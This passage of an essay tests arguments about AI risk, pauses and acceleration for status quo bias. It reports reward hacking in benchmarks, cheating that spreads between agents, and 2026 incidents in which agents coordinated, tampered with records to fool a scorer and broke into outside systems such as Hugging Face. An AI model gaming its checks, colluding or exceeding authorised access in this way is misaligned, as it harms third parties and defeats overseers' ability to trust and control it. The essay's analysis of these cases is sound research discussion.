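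They might also doubt that the cheating rate measures the danger, because the expected harm is the rate multiplied by the average harm per cheat. Flash's rate is about 78 times Astra's, so Astra would be more dangerous if its cheats did 100 times as much harm on average. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that more capable models could find cheats that do more damage and are harder to detect, so the consequences could grow even if the rate stayed the same. UK AISI also treats the cheating rates in its own tests as lower bounds, because the automated monitor may miss some cheats.

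*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a sign of worse trouble where the stakes are higher. That is plausible, but it is a separate step in the argument, and Gray Swan's benchmark of ordinary tasks doesn't test it.

Gray Swan's models differ in many ways besides how often they cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides cleaner pairs by changing what otherwise similar agents could see. Its 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, tested whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record).

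If the fear is that bad behaviour will spread among agents, an agent that works alone therefore gives less cause for concern. Requiring reviewers to reject every cheat they find offers little reassurance, because most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, agents did harm outside a test that OpenAI was running on them. The test, ExploitGym, was a set of hacking exercises, some of which had mistakenly been made impossible to solve. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

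*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave this kind of reason, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators had AI agents sort the reasons and lacked time to check the results carefully. The agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined anyway. At least one agent refused, and a reader discussing the report on LessWrong asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it.

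In September 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were recklessly willing to risk harm to finish the exercise.

An argument that people could lose control of AI has several links, and the incidents bear on them unequally.

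| Link | What the incidents add |
|---|---|
| Agents pursue a task by means nobody authorised | Both companies' agents did so |
| They continue despite signs of real harm | Some models did, while others stopped or became less likely to attack when they had better evidence |
| They work together and hide what they do | OpenAI's agents cooperated and tampered with records to fool the scorer; Anthropic found neither cooperation nor concealment |
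| They pursue goals beyond their task | Anthropic found no sign of this, and the OpenAI agents' reasons mostly concerned the test |
| People can't stop them | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, but one kind of monitor would have missed Anthropic's worst case |

These incidents give little support to the fear that AIs will develop ambitions of their own. But people might lose control of AIs even if that never happens. An agent that will do almost anything to complete its assigned task could do enormous harm once it is capable enough.

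None of the links involves newness. A tester could create a familiarity pair by comparing the agents with human security consultants who were hired to attack a practice system and broke into an unrelated company instead. Most clients would be alarmed. A person who is equally alarmed by the agents is responding to what they did. A person who judges either group more harshly than the other needs to explain the difference.

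The cooperation among OpenAI's agents is also evidence about whether AIs would form a coalition. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the rest, so AIs can at least act together as one side. But most of these agents ran on the same internal model, and many faced the same problem, which gave them an obvious reason to help each other. Their cooperation therefore doesn't show whether the AIs of rival companies would unite.

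Several findings could lower the concern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer, including whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, whether the developer's remedies would remove the cause, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI left out both whether training caused the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done worse. Anthropic looked for a single root cause and didn't find one.

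Anthropic found that, in a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A person whose worry depends on recklessness should be somewhat less worried by the newer models, but not in full proportion to the drop, because they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about predicting what they would do in the real world.

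### Mechanisms invented after the fact

In July, Anthropic had offered a simpler explanation, that the models attacked real companies because they mistook them for part of the simulation. This matched the models' written reasoning. Anthropic then restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. When the signs that it was on the real internet were clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Its stated belief evidently wasn't what kept it attacking, so Anthropic revised its account.

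The paired-case test has a weakness, which is that people can invent a causal story to justify an aversion to AI, and writing the story out as a chain may only make it more persuasive. Added detail should lower confidence instead, because each extra link could be false. If a story has eight links, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that they are all true is only about 43%.

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of building a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact". The two count a chatbot's bad behaviour as a sign of alien drives and attribute its good behaviour to training that taught it to seem friendly. The complaint is fair if no behaviour could count against the theory. But researchers can test the steps that would lead to extinction without observing an extinction, and experiments like Anthropic's can test some of them now.

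Enthusiasts can also hold a conclusion in a way that no evidence could count against. Barnett and colleagues argue that developers make AI safer by releasing it, noticing problems and correcting them, as engineers did with cars and planes. Both a year without accidents and an accident followed by a repair would seem to confirm this. To make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance what would count against it, such as a serious fault that survives several attempts to fix it. The evidence from the Anthropic incidents is mixed. The newer models are less reckless, but the company's checks before release had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe.

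People can also avoid the evidence by dismissing a causal link without saying why it would fail. Scott Alexander objects to the word "magic" for this reason in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Sceptics used to grant that AI might become powerful if companies could "magically" obtain billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and companies then obtained it by ordinary means.

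A tester can't edit a person's memory and repeat the test, but can ask them to say in advance how evidence should change their view. Just as Vaid preregistered the experiments, people arguing about AI can write down which results would weaken which links in their proposed mechanism, and roughly how much their worry or hope should change, before the results come in.

A person can reasonably stay worried after one link in an argument fails, because they may have other, independent reasons for the worry. If they see three independent ways AI could cause a disaster, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If new evidence rules one out, the chance falls to 19%, so they should be less worried but still worried. If their worry stays exactly the same each time they lose a reason, and they produce a new reason to replace it, the worry probably came before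 the reasons. The same is true of an optimist who replaces each lost reason with a new one and never becomes less confident.

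## Testing arguments for a pause or a slowdown

Proposals to slow AI down range from a two-week delay inside one company to a worldwide ban with no end date. Their supporters are defending different things, so a test may suggest status quo bias in the arguments for one proposal but not in those for another.

### What the advocates propose

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most drastic proposal. Their 2025 book, as described in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), calls on nations to enforce a treaty banning advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no expiry date, although they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

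In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, give the reasoning behind the ban. They argue that AI will not stop at the human level, that AI far above that level will very probably pursue goals of its own, which will very probably be the wrong ones, and that building something that powerful with the wrong goals would be lethal. None of these steps depends on AI being new. For the first step, they cite the board game Go, where AI needed only a year to go from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest every time.

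Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed that independent evaluators work inside each lab, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law to slow development instead. Under this law, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait longer. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version and may extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

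Some people think this is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, so that society has "the option to buy time". The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) describes these as tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary".

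| Proposal | What it would restrict | How it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's ban | Advanced AI, the computing behind it and research into algorithms | Governments decide to lift it |
| Lifland's pause | AI research and development | A negotiated slowdown replaces it, or talks fail |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a much stronger model to improve later ones | It runs out after 60 to 90 days unless an agency extends it |
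| The employees' letter | Nothing yet | Does not apply |

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks that doing too little to stop dangerous AI would be far worse than restricting AI too much (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). She calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" by comparison, and expects that badly designed rules would often just slow things down by accident, which would be a similarly small harm.

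### The test on pace

Yudkowsky, Soares, Lifland, Amodei and Grace all pass the reversal test on pace, because they want slower progress.

The letter is a less clear case, because someone could sign it and still think today's pace is right. Some signatories made their view of the pace clear in comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that going slower would give people "much-needed time". But John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said only that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate, so a tester would have to ask him about pace. The letter is about a different parameter, the world's ability to slow AI down. The signatories want to increase that ability, so they pass the test on this parameter.

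Critics of Amodei can also pass the test for status quo bias. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doesn't want the head of a company that is winning the race to decide how fast the race should go, but he also calls the present contest between a few unrestrained companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

Someone who passes the test may still be attached to the present, and so ask for too small a change. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comes close to accusing Amodei of this. He imagines someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, Häggström thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, when the only safe course was to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he raised his estimate to 85.

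In Lifland's modelling, a 60–90 day wait that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement in AI models would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

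In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Lifland estimates that the waiting period would add less than half a year. Amodei's reasoning therefore supports a longer delay than the one he has given a figure for.

Amodei's choice of a 60 to 90 day waiting period isn't strong evidence of status quo bias. The wait is only one part of the plan, an agency could lengthen it, and he may have chosen a figure that legislators would accept. A tester could ask him how long the wait should be if politics were no obstacle. If he still gave the same range, he would have to explain what researchers could finish in that time.

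### Would the models of 2022 be better?

Supporters of a ban or pause are in a more awkward position on capability, because they want to stop at or near today's level. A tester can ask them whether it would be better to go back to the models of 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. If they say no, the tester can ask why they would stop at today's models rather than next year's. Four years of progress is a large change, so it helps to go back one year at a time and ask where they would stop.

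Some advocates may say they would return to the models of 2022, which could not have broken into Hugging Face. Someone who thinks the harm from such attacks outweighs all the benefits of newer models has cited a mechanism by which greater capability does harm, and isn't defending today's level of capability.

Others will say that the danger begins above some threshold. Bensinger and colleagues' argument is about AI that surpasses people, and on that argument a return to 2022 would sacrifice useful tools without preventing the catastrophe. But nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. Suppose that each step up in capability brings a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it crosses the threshold, and that the chance of crossing is *h*. The expected result of one more step is

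(1 − *h*) − 100*h* = 1 − 101*h*

which is negative once *h* is above about 1%. A step down loses a benefit of 1 and gains no safety, because people have already found that the present level is survivable. Both directions are then worse. Bostrom and Ord would call it a remarkable coincidence for the present value to be the best one, but here it is no coincidence. Today's level is special because it is the highest that anyone has tried.

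A weakness of this answer is that people could have given it in 2022 or 2019. The advocate needs to say what has raised *h* since then. One possible reason is Amodei's first concern, that AI now helps build the next generation of AI, so each step may be larger and come sooner than the last. The break-ins of 2026 are another.

Grace can't give that answer so easily, since she was already arguing for a slowdown four years ago. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she wrote that people's first guess about whether to try it should be a strong "probably". If the world had stopped then, it would have lost four years of useful models and, so far, avoided no catastrophe. But this doesn't show that she was wrong, because a risk can be a bad one to take even if no harm results, as when a drunk driver gets home safely.

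A third answer relies on *path dependence*, which means that undoing a change does not restore the earlier state. If a government recalled every model newer than 2022, people would keep the copies they had downloaded, and researchers would still know how to train new ones. An advocate can wish that nobody had built models more advanced than those of 2022 and still see little point in going back. Part of this is easy to check, because download figures show roughly how many copies a recall would miss.

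Amodei answers that a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed it, because nobody could say what they would do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, and he calls them an almost endless source of insight.

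That explains why Amodei wants to slow down now and didn't before. It also seems to be a reason to wait for next year's models, which would be more informative still. Bostrom leans this way because he expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the actual system they mean to launch. But Amodei also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet, which is a reason not to wait. The best time to slow down would then be when models are capable enough to study but not yet capable of a catastrophe. Amodei may have the dates wrong, but he has identified a harm in slowing down too early and another in slowing down too late.

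Someone who says only that today's models are powerful enough hasn't identified any harm from having either more powerful or less powerful ones. They might well have said the same about the models of 2022, so a tester has reason to suspect status quo bias.

### A chip shortage

For the double reversal test, imagine that AI capability is rising by 10 points a year when a fire destroys the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips. The pace falls to 5 points a year. Three years later, new factories are about to open and end the shortage.

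1. When the shortage begins, ask the advocate whether governments should offset it, perhaps by paying for research that gets more out of each chip. Suppose this would add 5 points a year and bring the pace back to 10.
2. When the shortage is about to end, ask what should happen next. If governments did nothing at step 1, the pace will rise from 5 to 10 unless they limit the chips that labs can use. If they paid for the research, it will rise from 10 to 15 unless they cancel the gains.

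| When the shortage begins | When it ends | What the answers suggest | A reason that cites a mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it | Keep the pace at 5 | The advocate wants slower progress, whatever happens by default | Safety research needs the extra time |
| Accept it | Let the pace return to 10 | The advocate likes a slowdown that nobody has to impose | Limits on chips would push training into secret or hostile hands |
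| Offset it | Hold the pace at 10 | The advocate is defending the present pace | A harm from going slower and another from going faster |
| Offset it | Let the pace rise to 15 | The advocate wants faster progress | Faster progress brings cures sooner, but this conflicts with asking for a slowdown |

Someone who gives the first pair of answers is in a strong position because they prefer a slower pace whether it requires no action or a law.

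The second pair is harder to interpret. The advocate may really fear what enforcement would do, or may only have omission bias, since they welcome the slowdown until somebody has to act. The tester can change the story so that the new factories need a government permit to open, and doing nothing keeps the pace at 5. If the advocate would leave the permit unissued but would not have limited the chips, they may be reluctant to act rather than worried about the result. They could still reply that withholding a permit is much easier to enforce than limiting how labs use chips.

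An advocate of a slowdown will usually welcome a shortage, so the test is also worth running in the other direction. Suppose a glut of cheap chips doubles the pace of progress from 10 to 20, and governments respond with rules that halve it back to 10. When the glut ends, the rules will cut the pace to 5 unless governments repeal them. Someone who wants slower progress than today's should keep the rules, so an advocate who would repeal them to stay at 10 seems to prefer today's pace.

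Unlike a real pause, the shortage affects every lab in every country and nobody can cheat, so it helps separate Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause. He opposes stopping partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which wouldn't be a concern if a shortage stopped everyone equally. He also says that AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely. If he would welcome a two-year worldwide shortage, he objects to a pause mainly because it isn't feasible, but if he would pay to end the shortage, he thinks a pause is undesirable in itself.

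The story also assumes that progress returns to its old pace. wolajacy (2026) denies this in the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that AI advances because computing gets cheaper over the long run and investors keep spending more. wolajacy thinks a pause would probably end the boom, because investment depends on momentum and investors are easily frightened. Others fear the opposite, that labs would save up ideas and chips during a pause and leap ahead when it ended.

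Suppose again that superintelligence is 100 points away, or ten years at the old pace. Three years of shortage bring 15 points of progress, which leaves 85. If the pace then returns to 10 points a year, superintelligence arrives after 11.5 years in total. If investors stay away and the pace remains at 5, it takes 20 years. If the labs catch up completely, it still takes ten, so the shortage causes no delay. An advocate who answers the second question should therefore say which of these outcomes they expect.

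### The value of keeping the choice open

Many advocates of delay rely on *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. If launching superintelligence is irreversible and waiting is not, waiting may be worthwhile even for someone who expects the launch to go well.

Suppose that a launch has a 70% chance of a result worth +10 and a 30% chance of a result worth −20. Its expected value is

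0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1

so launching now is better than never launching. Suppose also that waiting costs 1. If waiting reveals how the launch would turn out, people will launch only when the news is good, and the expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6

If people learn nothing by waiting, they face the same gamble, worth 1, but have lost 1 to the delay, so the expected value is 1 − 1 = 0.

Waiting is therefore much better than launching now if it reveals the outcome and slightly worse if it doesn't. If the chance that it does is *q*, waiting is worth 6*q*, so it is better than launching now when *q* is more than one in six. Even an imperfect test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the system is safe, makes waiting worth 3.4.

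Amodei's question about what people would do with the extra time is in effect a question about *q*, which he thinks was close to zero in 2023 and is high now. Someone who can't name anything that waiting would reveal may prefer to wait but has no option-value argument for it. Likewise, an opponent who says that waiting is pointless should explain why a year of experiments on today's models would teach people so little. One possible reason is that some harms appear only when the public starts using a system.

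Bostrom points out that safety work both provides information about a system and makes it safer. In the example, if a delay provided no information but cut the chance of the bad outcome from 30% to 20%, launching would be worth 4 and waiting would be worth 3. Amodei's case for an extra year or two depends on both effects.

Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. If a company would launch regardless of the results, waiting is worth 0 in the example, even with perfect tests. This supports putting evaluators inside the labs, as Amodei wants, provided that somebody has the power to act on what they find.

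The employees' letter applies option value one step earlier, to the tools that would make waiting possible. In the example, being able to wait is worth 6 − 1 = 5 if waiting is informative. Even if there is only a 10% chance that waiting will ever be needed, it is worth giving up as much as 0.5 now to have those tools. A signatory can accept this without believing that today's pace is wrong.

### Delaying the Industrial Revolution

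Matthew Barnett of Mechanize challenged an option-value argument for delaying AI. Its proponent thought the changes from AI would probably be irreversible, and that a 2% better chance of an excellent future rather than a mediocre one mattered far more than reaching it ten years sooner. Barnett replied that every action is irreversible in a sense, and that large changes are generally less reversible than small ones, so the argument seemed to imply that people should delay all large changes. He asked whether it would have been good to delay the Industrial Revolution, and thought that following such a rule in the past would have delayed many kinds of material and moral progress.

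An argument fails this parity check if it rests entirely on AI being a big change that nobody can undo. The supporter answered that people in the eighteenth century could not have used any information they gained from a delay, and that a delay might have been right if they could have. The supporter added that industrialisation clearly went well overall in hindsight, but that this doesn't show caution would have been the wrong attitude at the time.

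The first part of the answer is good. Nobody in 1760 could have run an experiment to find out what two centuries of burning coal would do to the climate, so *q* was close to zero for the Industrial Revolution, but researchers can run experiments on AI models before a launch. The answer also commits the supporter to stop asking for delay if the experiments stop producing useful results.

The second part is weaker. People should judge a gamble by what they knew when they took it, but Barnett could accept that and still ask what anyone in 1760 knew that would have justified caution. Without a specific danger, the supporter would again be treating the size of the change as a reason to fear it. Barnett's challenge has less force against Bensinger and colleagues because they do name a specific danger, which involves AI pursuing goals, and they would have had no reason to expect that of steam engines.

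### How an attempt could backfire

Clarke's version of the reversal test applies to the attempt rather than the result. This matters here because some people would welcome slower AI progress but expect an attempt to slow it down to make things worse. Bostrom finds that a brief pause just before a full launch would often be best, but he warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

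One objection to a pause is that the lead might pass to someone less careful. Grace's 2022 essay lists this among the standard objections and attributes it to Scott Alexander, who argues that safety campaigners would mostly slow down the more careful American companies, so reckless ones would reach advanced AI first. This is plausible, and how bad it would be depends on who takes part in the pause. If only one company pauses, the problem arises immediately, whereas if the whole United States pauses, it arises once the pause outlasts the American lead over China. Lifland accepts this, which is why his plan has the United States resume development if negotiations fail.

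Enforcement could also do harm. On a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training frontier models. Max Hodak, a neurotechnology entrepreneur, objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). This objection is strongest against Yudkowsky and Soares, because their proposed ban includes research into algorithms, which one person can do with a laptop. It is much weaker against a waiting period at a few large companies, where embedded evaluators could check whether staff were complying.

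A pause could come at a bad time. If Bostrom is right that safety research goes fastest once the final system exists, a long pause before then would use up people's patience when pausing helps least. A long pause afterwards could also be dangerous, because systems just short of superintelligence might already help people make biological weapons or push countries towards war, so the world could be riskier during the pause than it is today. And if labs do leap ahead when a pause ends, researchers would have less time to study each new model than if nobody had paused.

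These objections have mechanisms, and advocates can use most of them to design a better pause. But opponents sometimes treat a possible way to fail as a certain one. In 2022, Grace thought that people who discuss AI tend to treat any nonzero force as unlimited. They dismiss a delay because it can't last forever, or a rule because it would miss some dangerous projects. She admits that this may be unfair. A tester can check by asking an opponent how probable the failure is.

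The answer can be used in the option-value example, where a pause that works and is informative is better than launching now by 5. If a pause that backfires is worse than launching now by 8, an attempt with a 50% chance of working and a 20% chance of backfiring has an expected gain of 2.5 − 1.6 = 0.9. If the chance of backfiring is 40%, the attempt has an expected loss of 0.7, even though it is still more likely to help than to harm.

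### Would a temporary pause become permanent?

Some people who could accept a short pause fear that nobody would end it, an argument Barnett has made at length. Officials might refuse to lift the pause until companies proved that their systems were safe, and no company could prove that an AI wasn't hiding its intentions. People who disliked AI for other reasons, such as losing their jobs, would have an interest in keeping the pause in place.

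Pauses have sometimes been lifted and sometimes become permanent. Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and soon resumed them under new guidelines. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest reactors, which led to the closure of every nuclear plant in the country.

Grace's 2022 essay contains more evidence, though she collected it to show that restraint is normal. She listed valuable technologies that people have slowed down because of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning, and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium linked to 500,000 deaths a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. The list is good evidence that societies can slow a technology without a world government. It is also evidence that they can take decades to start again,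 and that many people may die in the meantime.

Grace now thinks there is little risk that a pause in AI development would last an extremely long time. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also suspects her opponents assume that today's society must make the decision now because future societies will be much less capable of acting.

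This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people would lose interest. It doesn't answer wolajacy, who thinks people might want to restart and find the money gone. It doesn't fully answer Barnett either, because the people who wanted AI back might not control the rules. The strep A ban eventually ended, but people had wanted a vaccine the whole time it was in force.

The option-value example shows how much confidence in a restart an advocate needs. Suppose that waiting reveals the outcome, but that after good news there is only a chance *p* that people will end the pause. Waiting is then worth

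7*p* − 1

which is better than launching now if *p* is more than two in seven, or about 29%. So a person can think that a pause would probably become permanent and still reasonably support one, as long as it would be informative.

Grace's main claim is stronger because it concerns stakes. If a bad launch is worth −*B* instead of −20, launching now is worth 7 − 0.3*B*, and a pause that never ends is worth −1. The permanent pause is better when *B* is more than about 27. Someone who believes that a failed launch would kill everyone and prevent all future generations will put *B* far above that, and will rightly care little about whether the pause ends. Someone who takes a person-affecting view may disagree completely. In Bostrom's timing model, which takes that view, a successful launch could add more than a thousand years to the average life, while a failed one would shorten it by about 40.

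Grace and her critics therefore disagree about the value of what could be lost, and no reversal test will settle that. A tester can still check whether someone's fear that a pause would become permanent fits the proposal. Inertia would prolong Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty, which would stay in force until governments agreed to lift it, but would end Amodei's waiting period, which runs out unless an agency acts. A critic who is equally afraid that either would become permanent isn't responding to how they work.

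## Testing arguments for acceleration

Bostrom, who devised the reversal test with Ord in 2006, made a detailed case in 2026 for building superintelligence soon. He adopted a person-affecting view for this analysis and worked out which launch date would give people alive today the longest and best lives.

### Surgery rather than roulette

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and launching superintelligence to an operation. Without the operation, the patient may live for several more months, but the daily risk of death slowly grows. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, the patient will gain many healthy years. Some writers compare launching superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because someone who refuses to play is safe.

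On this analogy, the status quo is risky too. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity also faces catastrophic risks that have nothing to do with AI. Bostrom responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by arguing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

The reply is right about each person now alive. But if nobody builds superintelligence, people will die over many decades and leave descendants, whereas a failed launch could leave nobody alive. The two outcomes are equivalent only on a view that gives no weight to people who haven't been born yet.

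### The 97% threshold

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years. He assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07%. People would then live for about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

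(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true when *x* is below about 97%.

The general version also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life in each case. Someone with a constant yearly chance *m* of dying lives 1/*m* years on average, so never launching is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ and launching is worth (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better when

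*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

The threshold depends heavily on how much superintelligence would improve people's lives.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Quality of life | Highest risk at which launching is better than never launching |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | Unchanged | 97% |
| 60 years | Twice as good | 67% |
| 40 years | Twice as good | 50% |
| 60 years | Unchanged | 33% |

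The 97% threshold also depends on how bad a failure would be. Some readers objected that a failed launch could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. If a failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the threshold would fall to 49%.

### Choosing a launch date

A threshold of 97% doesn't mean that people should launch at a risk of 97%, because they might do much better by waiting. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the risk starts at *p*₀ and safety research cuts it by a fixed fraction *g* each year. The risk after *t* years is

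*p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*)

Waiting makes the launch safer, but some of the people alive today die before it happens. His formula for the best date implies that they should launch once the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

and should launch immediately if it is already lower than that. The table applies this rule to a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly cut in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
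|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is short when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and also when it is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work.

However, the model overstates how many people would die during a delay. Bostrom gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. This produces the right life expectancy, but it also implies that about 200 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. The real rate is lower because most people are still far from old age. If safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year, an immediate launch is best in the model at any risk below 32%. With the real death rate, the limit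 is about 12%. The limit would rise as today's population aged, but the best delays are still longer than those in the table. Bostrom keeps the 1-in-40 figure as the starting point for his more complicated models.

In those models, people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer to launch, because the extra centuries matter less to them. People who dislike risk should also wait longer. People should launch sooner if life afterward would be much better as well as longer.

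The rate of safety research may also change. Bostrom expects moderate progress until somebody has built the actual system, and then very fast progress for a few weeks or months, until the easiest discoveries run out. He expects progress to remain fairly fast for about another year, then slow and eventually almost stop. His example rates for the four stages after the system is built are 70%, 25%, 5 or 10%, and 2% a year.

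By the rule above, waiting is worthwhile during the 70% stage if the risk is above 2%, during the 25% stage if it is above 8%, and during a 5% stage only if it is above 32%. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready and the 70% stage lasts four months. Researchers cut the risk to about 13% in that stage and to 10% over the following year, in the 25% stage. People should then launch, because further research would reduce the risk too slowly to justify the deaths in the meantime.

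If people can also change how quickly they develop the system, they should often speed up. In one of Bostrom's cases, the system would be ready in five years by default, but the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

Bostrom's argument passes the reversal test because he has calculated a local optimum for the launch date and can explain why moving it either way would be worse. An earlier launch would be too dangerous, and a later one would come after too many people had died. He also isn't defending the date that present trends would produce, since in many of his cases he would launch earlier.

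Clarke would ask about the attempt to change when superintelligence arrives, as well as the arrival date itself. Bostrom admits that nobody can simply choose that date, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. An attempt to speed up could backfire too, for instance if companies reached the capability sooner by neglecting safety research and then refused to pause. In the example above, a company that skipped the pause would launch at a risk of 20% instead of 10%. Someone who accepts Bostrom's advice to go quickly should therefore ask how likely the pause is to happen.

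### Would people give up 1,400-year lives?

The threshold can also help a tester look for status quo bias in people's reactions to the gamble. Imagine two societies:

1. In the first, people can expect to live 40 more years. They can launch a superintelligence that will either raise this to 1,400 years or, with probability *x*, kill everyone.
2. In the second, people can already expect to live 1,400 more years, thanks to medicine that an AI runs. They discover a flaw in the AI that has a probability *x* of killing everyone tomorrow. They can remove the danger by shutting the AI down permanently, but then they will live only 40 more years.

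Both societies are choosing between 40 years for certain and a 1 − *x* chance of 1,400 years. If only these numbers matter, a person should give both the same advice.

| Advice to the first society | Advice to the second society | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Keep the AI | The person accepts the gamble whichever outcome is the status quo |
| Don't launch | Shut it down | The person rejects the gamble whichever outcome is the status quo |
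| Don't launch | Keep the AI | Status quo bias, unless another difference explains the answers |
| Launch | Shut it down | Progress bias, unless another difference explains the answers |

At any risk below 97%, under Bostrom's formula, the first society should launch the AI and the second should keep it. The formula can't favour the status quo, because it doesn't depend on which life expectancy people already have.

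The test is harder for people who oppose the launch. Someone who thinks a 10% risk of extinction is too high should also tell the second society to give up 1,360 years of life per person to avoid it, and they may well hesitate to do so. Concern for future generations can justify rejecting the gamble in both societies, but it doesn't explain rejecting it only in the first, because extinction would prevent the same future generations in either case.

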